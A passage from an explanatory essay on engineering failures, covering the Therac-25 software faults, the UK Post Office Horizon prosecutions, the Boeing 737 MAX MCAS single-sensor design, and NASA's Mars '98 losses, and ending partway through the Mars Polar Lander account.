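AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. One of them reportedly said it could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, asked whether there had been other overexposures, and by his account AECL's staff told him they knew of none. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since the company surely knew at least about Hamilton and Yakima. AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found none. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the machine displayed Malfunction 54 again.

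Hager took the machine out of service that day and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. By repeating the sequence, they eventually reproduced the malfunction. It occurred only when the typing was fast enough, and Hager had to practice before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that it depended on speed.

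The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. The program's tasks shared information through common variables. In simplified form, they interacted as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved the cursor to the bottom line. The task that handled the keyboard then marked the prescription as complete.
2. The data-entry routine read the mode, chose the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
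3. A delay routine ran once for each magnet and was responsible for spotting edits. It looked for them only while a certain flag was on, and it turned that flag off at the end of its first run. It therefore missed any edit made while the later magnets were being set.
4. Within the eight seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line. A separate task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
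5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found the prescription marked complete and moved on without reading the mode again.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, while the screen showed the corrected prescription. The software seems to have had no check that the beam settings matched the turntable position. Slower operators were less likely to trigger the fault, which helps explain why engineers who tested the machine carefully saw nothing wrong.

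AECL's first remedy was to write to clinics on 15 April, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and on 2 May it declared the machine defective.

After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, examined his Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers had always tripped when a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. Borger worked out that the students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, and that some of their sequences triggered the same software error as at Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the error only blew a fuse.

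The Therac-20's clean record was therefore evidence about its hardware, not about the code that AECL reused in the Therac-25. An independent safeguard can hide the faults it protects against unless someone asks why it keeps tripping, which is a reason to record and investigate each blown fuse. The safeguard is still worth having, since the Therac-25 had the same error and no such circuits to contain it.

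### Yakima and the counter

AECL and the FDA were still negotiating a plan of corrections when the sixth overdose occurred. On 17 January 1987, an operator at Yakima turned the turntable to the mirror position to check a patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. The beam came on while the mirror was still in place. AECL's staff checked the hardware for a week before they looked at the software, where they found a second fault, unrelated to the one at Tyler.

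While the machine waited for the operator, the program ran a set-up test several hundred times. Another routine checked the turntable only if a shared variable was not zero. To keep the value above zero, the programmer had the test add one to it on every pass. But the variable was a single byte, which can hold no number larger than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at that moment. As a simple correction, each pass now sets the variable to a fixed nonzero value.

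AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident, but the company had not yet installed them. In February 1987, the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment, and the advice stood until August. AECL finally agreed to add the turntable potentiometer and a circuit, independent of the software, that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. In an FDA memorandum, the head of the agency's radiological products division said he was not convinced that the software was free of other serious faults.

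Hardware safeguards address that doubt better than further testing could, because they limit the damage from errors nobody has found. Ed Miller, who handled the case at the FDA, concluded that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem but was confident the new protections would prevent another catastrophe. The Vancouver clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned that many engineers still have too much confidence in software. Software often controls the remaining hardware backups, she noted, so they may not be independent of it.

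Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of AECL's software development, management or quality control, and had to infer most of what they wrote about these. The programmer left the company in 1986. None of the employees questioned in one lawsuit could describe the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled before the lawyers could take the programmer's testimony. No one can now determine which errors caused the overdoses at Marietta and Hamilton or the first one at Yakima. In 1985 AECL found a problem with the cursor-up key at Marietta and another clinic and thought it had fixed the problem, but no one knows whether this was related to the Tyler fault. The account therefore explains how the machine failed much better than it explains why AECL answered its customers as it did. FDA investigators noted that the company had no procedure for following up reports of suspected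 accidents, which could explain part of its behaviour even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office contracts with postmasters, often local shopkeepers, to run its branches. In 1999 it began to introduce Horizon, a system developed by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Horizon records each transaction and, at the end of a trading period of four or five weeks, calculates how much cash and stock the branch should have. The postmaster compares this with what is there. If a software error makes the calculated figure too high, the discrepancy looks the same as missing money.

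Postmasters began complaining of false figures almost as soon as Horizon was introduced, according to the first volume of the final report of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the system's introduction that it could show gains and losses that were not real. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this about the original version, and that employees of both companies knew of similar errors in the version that replaced it in 2010. The Post Office nevertheless told courts, directly or by implication, that the data was wholly reliable. It brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales from 2000 until 2013, while separate authorities prosecuted in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

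About 555 postmasters sued the Post Office in a group action led by Alan Bates. Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) records that the Post Office blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime by the claimants, and counterclaimed for fraud. Halfway through the trial, it asked Fraser, the judge, to step down. He refused, and later accepted the claimants' main arguments. Experts for the two sides had agreed that Horizon had numerous bugs, yet the Post Office still would not consider any explanation that did not blame the claimants. Fraser called this attitude "institutional obstinacy" and, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, compared it to maintaining that the Earth is flat.

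The Post Office had denied for years that it or Fujitsu could insert, change or delete a branch's transactions without the postmaster's knowledge, but the court found at trial that Fujitsu could. The denial mattered because, if nobody outside a branch can alter its accounts, suspicion naturally falls on the people inside.

The law made this suspicion hard to rebut. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, which saves them from hearing proof about every till and cash machine. But a postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it. BCS, the British professional body for computing, has called for a review of the presumption (BCS, 2025), and the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in 2025.

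Many defendants faced charges of both theft and false accounting. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting, since a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. Suspended postmasters who were later reinstated had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. An innocent person could therefore have good reason to plead guilty or pay, and anyone who trusted Horizon would have seen the plea or payment as confirmation that the money was missing.

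The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon evidence. Between 50 and 60 more were prosecuted but not convicted, and many of them still lost their standing in their communities. By mid-2025, the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants. Some had lost a few hundred pounds or less, while others had gone to prison or become bankrupt or seriously ill. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams considers the connection a real possibility, but he could not make a definite finding because he had no medical evidence and may not rule on liability. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. For good reasons, the Post Office did not cross-examine the witnesses who described these effects.

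After the volume appeared, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologized and admitted in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* that the organization "did not listen to postmasters". In September 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published *In Your Own Words* (2025), a collection of personal accounts about health. In July 2026, the inquiry's website still listed Volume 1 as the published part of the final report. The inquiry must give everyone it criticizes a chance to respond before it publishes the rest, as the legal blogger ObiterJ explained in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025). The Cabinet Office's online dashboard, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October 2026, reports the government's progress on the recommendations. The number of cases under examination may still grow. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters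 for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support, and its reviews of those cases are running late, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### How a report becomes evidence against the person who makes it

When someone reports harm, an organization has to weigh a fault in the system against other explanations. AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ per treatment, but that figure left out the kind of error that was actually present. Suppose that one radiation treatment in a million is followed by an unexplained burn unrelated to the machine. If AECL's figure were correct, the unrelated cause would be 100,000 times as likely as the computer error. A hospital that believed the figure would reasonably look for another cause, such as the patient's heating pad.

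If an organization treats a software fault as impossible, no number of reports will convince it otherwise. The Post Office ruled out faults in Horizon, so it could explain a shortfall only as a mistake or a crime by the postmaster. A postmaster who denied both then looked dishonest as well as short of money. Complaints from other branches did not weaken the Post Office's confidence in the software, because it explained each one the same way.

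If an organization merely considers a fault very unlikely, several reports can change its mind, but only if someone compares them. One burn at one hospital could have many causes, but similar burns at four hospitals with the same model of machine are much harder to explain away. The hospitals could not make this comparison while AECL told them there were no other cases. They learned of the other accidents largely from one another, and in 1986 they formed a user group that pressed the company for information and more hardware protection. The Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, formed in 2009, brought together people with similar complaints about Horizon. How organizations handle early warnings is also at issue in Boeing's conduct between the two 737 MAX crashes and in the alerts that preceded an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

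Organizations can't reasonably be expected to believe every complaint. Most of the Therac-25's malfunctions were harmless, and Williams accepts that some shortfalls resulted from mistakes in the branches. But organizations should try tests that could show the software to be at fault. AECL ran the machine and waited for it to fail, but a fault that depends on a few seconds of fast typing will rarely appear that way. Hager instead relied on the operator's memory and reproduced what she had done.

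AECL and the Post Office were in different positions, however. A radiation burn is physical evidence independent of the machine's records, whereas a false shortfall exists only in relation to a figure that Horizon produced. AECL also faced a regulator that could declare its product defective, and the advice to stop routine treatment came less than two years after the first overdose. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and, in England and Wales, the prosecutor. It also collected money from postmasters it blamed for shortfalls.

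The cases differ most in what people knew. Leveson and Turner do not show that anyone at AECL knew of either software fault before it injured a patient. The most damaging evidence against AECL is its statement to Hager that there had been no other overexposures, which could reflect concealment or very poor communication within the company. At Fujitsu and the Post Office, some employees knew that Horizon could produce false losses while the Post Office was telling courts that it did not. Overconfidence in software cannot explain the conduct of those employees, though it may explain that of colleagues who did not know. Williams calls the original system's supposed accuracy a "fiction" that the Post Office maintained, and has left the detailed evidence of who knew what for a later volume.

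## Dependence on a single sensor

At the time of the overdoses, the Therac-25 relied on software alone to check its turntable. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a similar weakness, known as single-sensor dependence. A software function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on one sensor's reading, with no independent check, even though the aircraft carried two such sensors. False readings triggered MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

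### What MCAS was for

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. A small vane on each side of the 737's nose turns with the airflow, and a sensor measures the vane's angle.

In 2011, Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote largely from Boeing's internal records. At high angles of attack, the new engines tended to push the nose up further. In a steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column's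 resistance slacken, although the rules required it to change smoothly. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the 737 MAX's nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, as described in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training, which was a commercial target.

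MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two flight control computers, each connected to the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side, and only one ran MCAS on any flight. The computers took turns, starting with the left one after each power-up. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

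The designers assumed that pilots who used the switches would bring the aircraft fully back into balance. If pilots corrected only partly, the next MCAS movement started from a worse position. Two uncorrected movements were enough to take the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one movement, because using them reset the function. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the electric motor from moving the stabilizer nose-down. Boeing had MCAS override this protection when active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

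### Lion Air flight 610

In late October 2018, the captain's speed and altitude readings kept disappearing on a Lion Air 737 MAX that was about two months old. On 28 October, a maintenance engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a repaired unit that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT concluded that the repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated it in 2017, using a test instrument with a switch in the wrong position. The company had no written instructions for that instrument. A proper installation test would have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the test values, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft.

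The old sensor produced signals that the aircraft's computers identified as invalid, so warning flags replaced the captain's readings. The new sensor produced plausible but incorrect readings.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook from take-off, warning of a stall. MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times in about 3 minutes 40 seconds before the captain cut the power to the stabilizer motor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned that the aircraft was diving. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer with a hand wheel. Afterwards the captain reported three warnings about speed, altitude and control pressure, but did not mention the shaking column or cutting the motor's power. The procedures for the reported speed and altitude faults did not include a test of the sensor's reading.

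Boeing planned to compare the two sensors to alert pilots, but did not use the comparison to restrain MCAS. The alert was supposed to appear when the sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. By mistake, the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20 percent of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. KNKT concluded that the crew would most likely have reported the alert if it had appeared, and that the matching repair procedure would have exposed the bad sensor.

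Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning, 29 October, with 189 people on board. It was the first flight of the day, so the left computer was active again. If the aircraft had stayed powered up overnight, the right computer, which had a good sensor, would presumably have been active instead.

The control column began to shake as the nose wheel left the runway. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps, then retracted them again without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. For more than five minutes, the captain countered each movement with the trim switches and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet, while the first officer read a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much correction the aircraft needed. The table shows the stabilizer's position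 during the last minute on the cockpit scale, where zero is fully nose-down.

| Local time | Movement | Position afterwards | First officer's pull (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | Automatic, nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | – |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, nose-down for 3 seconds; first officer, nose-up for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
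| 6:31:27 | MCAS, nose-down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, nose-down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 |

The captain had kept the aircraft under control by holding this value above 5. The first officer used the switches too briefly, and with the flaps retracted the switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. His pull on the column peaked at 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short periods. The flight data recording ended at 6:31:54.

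### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's transport ministry said the left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after take-off, the state news agency ENA (2022) reported. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* says the crew reported a flight control problem to air traffic control shortly before contact was lost.

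After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew cut power to the stabilizer motor, as the earlier Lion Air crew had done. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the hand wheel extremely hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew then restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

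### How one sensor came to be enough

Boeing's hazard analysis rated failures by their effect as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic. The rating determined how much protection a function needed. A Major failure was allowed to occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a Hazardous one at most once in 10 million. Under FAA guidance, no single failure, however rare, should be able to cause a catastrophe.

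Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as Major in normal flight because it expected pilots to notice the movement, hold the nose up with the column, and use the switches to remove the strain. They could also cut the power to the motor, though Boeing did not think they would need to. A Major rating did not require a study tracing the effects of each component's failure, or one working backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Those two studies were the most likely to have exposed the problem.

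A single sensor easily met the standard for a Major failure, which allows no more than one in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing had counted 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in 10 million hours. KNKT calculated a worse rate for the MAX, one in a million, but its figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single failure in a small fleet. Even that rate would have been acceptable for a Major failure, though not for a Hazardous one. The choice of one sensor therefore depended much more on the rating than on the sensor's reliability.

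The rating dated from a weaker version of MCAS. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It reviewed the hazard assessment but kept the rating, and did not update every safety document that regulators relied on. Boeing had tested an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees in the simulator but never one of 2.5 degrees.

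Those tests also did not include a false sensor reading, which would have set off the other alarms as well. Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement. Boeing examined combinations of sensor failures that could mislead the pilots about speed and altitude. It treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading from the other as independent events and found the combination extremely improbable, but a false reading alone was enough to activate MCAS.

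Boeing expected pilots to respond within about four seconds. FAA guidance on testing flight-guidance failures allows at least one second for a pilot to recognize a failure and, in most phases of flight, at least three more before the pilot acts. Because these are minimum delays for a test, they are weak evidence that an airline crew will respond that quickly. On flight 610, the captain pulled the column within two seconds of the first activation, but took ten seconds to use the switches, which was the response the hazard assessment required.

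Boeing already had evidence that pilots could respond more slowly. In 2012, two of its pilots flew a steep turn in a simulator while the stabilizer moved without a command. One, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. In an email on 1 November, an engineer asked whether Boeing should design for a Hazardous failure or rate it Catastrophic on "the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

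Boeing kept the Hazardous rating for these rarer flight conditions, provided that pilots were trained to recognize the movement and worked as a team. It repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. Two senior managers who approved the 2016 redesign told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that they had not known about that result.

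The session showed that a trained test pilot could take longer to respond than the assumption allowed, even with the weaker MCAS. One slow pilot out of two, in an extreme manoeuvre, is too little evidence to estimate how often airline pilots would be slow, but it was a reason to test more pilots after the redesign, with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms. NTSB (2019) later recommended that the FAA address how safety assessments treat multiple alarms.

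### The questions engineers asked

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also performed safety approvals on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could affect MCAS, or whether something checked the reading. Boeing told the committee that company experts had considered a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation, and had concluded that pilots could manage both with familiar techniques.

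The issue came up again on 13 June 2016, when a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his corrections during a low-speed manoeuvre. The same engineer recommended entering this in Boeing's problem-tracking system. Two days later, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". This was wrong for faults like the one on flight 610, where the signal looked valid. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but acknowledged that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of balance.

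At a meeting on 22 June, engineers decided to raise the angle at which MCAS activated so it would no longer interfere with that manoeuvre. They saw no need to redesign MCAS to handle false readings, because a false reading would also trigger other systems, including the stall warning, and the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. They also decided against further flight tests. KNKT later found that these other reactions had made the problem harder to recognize. The stall warning shakes the control column, and the noise may have drowned out the sound of the wheel that turns whenever the stabilizer moves.

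The committee found these emails among roughly 600,000 pages of records, after two crashes had shown which questions mattered. Engineers on any large project raise many concerns that turn out to be harmless, so these questions alone do not show that Boeing was careless. The answers are stronger evidence, because engineers could have fed a plausible false reading into a simulator to test the claim that MCAS would shut down.

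Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column. Boeing reused the idea on the MAX without these safeguards, although the tanker had shown that a second sensor was technically feasible.

### When a second sensor helps

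A second sensor does not automatically make a function safer. Suppose that each sensor has a one-in-a-million chance, an invented figure, of reading falsely high on a flight.

| Arrangement | Probability of a false activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | p | 1 in 1 million |
| Two independent sensors, either of which can trigger the function | 2p − p² | About 1 in 500,000 |
| Two independent sensors that must both read high | p² | 1 in 1 trillion |
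| The same, but 1 percent of each sensor's failures affect both | 0.01p + (0.99p)² | About 1 in 100 million |
| The same, but every failure affects both | p | 1 in 1 million |

If either sensor can trigger the function, adding a second one roughly doubles the risk of a false activation. Alternating between the sensors, as the MAX did, does not change the risk. The risk falls greatly only if the function is disabled when the sensors disagree, and this benefit shrinks quickly if both sensors can fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 1 percent of failures affect both sensors, a false activation is about 10,000 times more likely than it would be if the sensors failed independently. Ariane 5's identical guidance units correspond to the last row of the table.

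The faulty Lion Air sensor also had a common-cause failure. Each sensor had two devices for converting the vane's angle into an electrical signal, one for the computer that ran MCAS and one for the computer that ran the stall warning. Tests indicated that Xtra Aerospace's instrument, with its switch in the wrong position, could introduce the same error into both. Comparing the two signals would have seemed to confirm the false reading. A comparison between an aircraft's left and right sensors would fail in the same way if a repair shop made the same mistake with both.

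Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so an aircraft that disables MCAS when they disagree would lose it whenever either sensor failed. This is acceptable because MCAS matters only in unusual conditions. A function that must keep working would need a third sensor or some other way to identify the faulty one.

After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to activate only if both sensors agree, to act only once in response to a false reading, and never to move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counter with the control column. The first change protects against one bad sensor, and the other two limit the harm if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

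### The dispute over the crews

KNKT criticized the design of MCAS but also documented failings by Lion Air's crew and maintenance staff. The first officer's training records noted repeated difficulty handling aircraft, and on the flight he took several minutes to find the right checklist. The captain did not clearly divide the work between them, and neither pilot declared an emergency. The previous crew survived the same fault, which is good evidence that recovery was possible. But that crew had discussed the replaced sensor with the engineer and had a third pilot in the cockpit, and MCAS still activated 12 times before the captain cut power to the stabilizer trim motor.

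Ethiopia's investigators took a narrower view of flight 302. Their final report, released in December 2022, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false sensor reading (reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, then published separate criticisms, a step Flightradar24 called highly unusual. NTSB (2022) explained that Ethiopia had left the American comments out of the report.

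The two agencies considered the pilots' errors a critical contributing factor in the crash, though they did not deny Boeing's part in it (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023). The NTSB criticized the crew's "inadequate use" of manual controls and said the airline had not trained its pilots to respond to an unexpected nose-down movement (WTOP, *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash*, 2022). Both agencies also complained that Ethiopia had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders (Aviation Week, *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*).

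Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country that built the aircraft. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB makes the NTSB's position somewhat more credible, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

They also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian investigators suspected a production defect and pointed out that nobody had found a dead bird near the flight path. The lack of a dead bird is weak evidence against a bird strike because, according to the news story *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*, searchers covered only part of the area, a week after the accident, and never recovered the sensor. The NTSB therefore had to infer the bird strike without the most useful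 piece of physical evidence. The answer matters little for the design of MCAS, because birds and ground equipment had damaged such sensors many times before and Boeing had to expect false readings either way.

The NTSB also said the Ethiopian report was misleading when it faulted the lack of documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. The timing supports the NTSB, although Boeing's first bulletin after the Lion Air crash did not mention MCAS. However, sending information to an airline does not show that its pilots had practised the response.

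The flight recorders provide strong evidence of what the pilots did, including leaving the engines at take-off thrust, but they cannot show how many other crews would have done better with the same alarms. The Ethiopian investigators had good grounds for saying that MCAS started the dive, but to support their claim that the dive was "unrecoverable", they needed to analyze when recovery became impossible. The crew's control of speed was central to that question because the stabilizer became harder to move by hand as the aircraft flew faster.

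## Schedule and cost targets

When Boeing strengthened MCAS in 2016, it did not test how pilots would respond if the stronger version acted on a false reading. The company was trying to catch up with a rival, so deadline pressure is an obvious possible cause. Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date or a budget that reduces the time, staff or authority given to safety work. To show that it caused an accident, investigators need evidence that a target led people to leave out work that would have exposed the defect. They can often show that the work would have exposed the defect by doing it after the accident. It is harder to show that a target was the reason for leaving it out, because people seldom record that they skipped a test for lack of time or money.

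### The budget for Mars '98

During the 1990s, NASA's administrator, Dan Goldin, promoted a policy called "faster, better, cheaper", under which the agency flew smaller missions more often and for less money. Supporters pointed to Mars Pathfinder, which landed at a much lower cost than the Viking landers of the 1970s (NASA, 2013). NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) then developed two spacecraft as a single project, Mars '98. Mars Climate Orbiter was to study the weather and relay radio signals, and Mars Polar Lander was to land near the south pole. Lockheed Martin built both. NASA lost the orbiter on 23 September 1999 and the lander on 3 December.

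Goldin appointed an independent team to compare these failures with recent successes. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) lists the following costs in 1999 dollars.

| Project | What the money bought | Development cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | One orbiter, partly from existing designs and instruments | About $250 million, including the value of what it inherited | Success |
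| Mars Pathfinder | A lander and a small rover | About $200 million | Success |
| Mars '98 | An orbiter and a lander, with about three times Pathfinder's science | About $190 million | Both lost |

The team concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30 percent, partly because Lockheed Martin had made an aggressive proposal. The launch date was fixed because spacecraft can leave for Mars during only about one month in every 26. The choice of rocket limited the weight, and NASA had already selected the scientific instruments. With the cost also fixed, only the safety margins and the risk could change.

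JPL's managers believed they could not increase the cost, and they gave NASA headquarters a positive picture instead of a rigorous account of the risks. Headquarters took this as agreement that JPL could meet the requirements. The policy had no agreed definition, so each project manager decided what counted as a prudent risk.

JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes how schedule and cost targets affected the lander. To stay within the budget, JPL assigned only about ten people to the project and relied on Lockheed Martin for daily supervision. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few people worked 80. Many important technical areas had only one person working on them. Managers had also chosen a rocket that could carry 565 kilograms to Mars, compared with 950 for Pathfinder's, so engineers spent time cutting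 weight instead of reducing risk. Work records document the overtime, but the review board's claim that these conditions led to a breakdown in communication is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel built up momentum in the wheels, and the spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's path slightly. Navigators at JPL calculated the change using a file from Lockheed Martin's ground software that gave the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time).

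NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the software recorded thruster impulse in pound-force seconds, although the specification required newton-seconds. One pound of force equals about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the numbers as newton-seconds, underestimated the impulse of every firing by that factor. The spacecraft's own computer did the calculation in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

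The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter daily so the effect of sunlight would cancel out. They later decided the flips were unnecessary but did not tell the navigators, who assumed the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, which had symmetrical solar panels.

Formatting errors made the thruster files unusable until April 1999. Within a week of first using them, the navigators saw that something was wrong with the figures. But they could directly measure only motion toward or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways. Through the spring and summer, different methods of calculating the orbiter's path gave different answers, and one consistently put it closer to Mars than the others did. The navigators discussed the problem by email instead of filing a report in JPL's formal problem-tracking system.

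On 15 September, the team made a fourth course correction, intended to take the orbiter past Mars at an altitude of 226 kilometres. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. Engineers thought the orbiter could survive at 80. Its actual altitude was about 57 kilometres, and it either broke up in the atmosphere or continued into orbit around the Sun.

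The team had discussed a fifth correction shortly before arrival, but nobody had done the analysis or tests for one, and the automatic arrival sequence left no time to carry it out. Another concern was that a different orbit might delay the orbiter past December, when the lander would need it as a relay. NASA's board lists this concern alongside the others without ranking them, so the deadline may not have been decisive.

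Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later the investigation had reached the unit error. The board named this error as the root cause, under a draft NASA definition that selected the first controllable mistake in the chain. It was the proximate defect, and most of the organizational causes appear in the board's list of eight contributing causes:

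- Errors in modelling the spacecraft's changes in velocity, which nobody detected
- Navigators who were unfamiliar with the spacecraft
- The decision not to make the fifth course correction
- Systems engineering that did not manage the change from development to operations
- Poor communication between parts of the project
- Too few navigators
- Inadequate training
- Inadequate checking of the ground software

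The list does not mention cost or schedule. The board connected them to the failure four months later in its second report, NASA (2000). It found that the Mars programme had accepted large cuts in money and staff, which the project did not challenge, and that managers seemed more concerned with cost and schedule than with risk. Managers had also chosen not to fully involve JPL's technical divisions, to save money. The board thought closer oversight of areas such as navigation and flight software could have identified problems. This is an inference, but the error emerged quickly once navigators and engineers compared notes, which supports it.

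### Mars Polar Lander

The lander probably crashed because its software mistook the unfolding of its legs for a landing. JPL's review board reconstructed the sequence:

1. The software read the touchdown sensor on each leg every 10 milliseconds. If a sensor was on for two readings in a row, the software recorded a touchdown.
2. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the movement could switch a sensor on for 5 to 33 milliseconds. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, and a pulse of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did.
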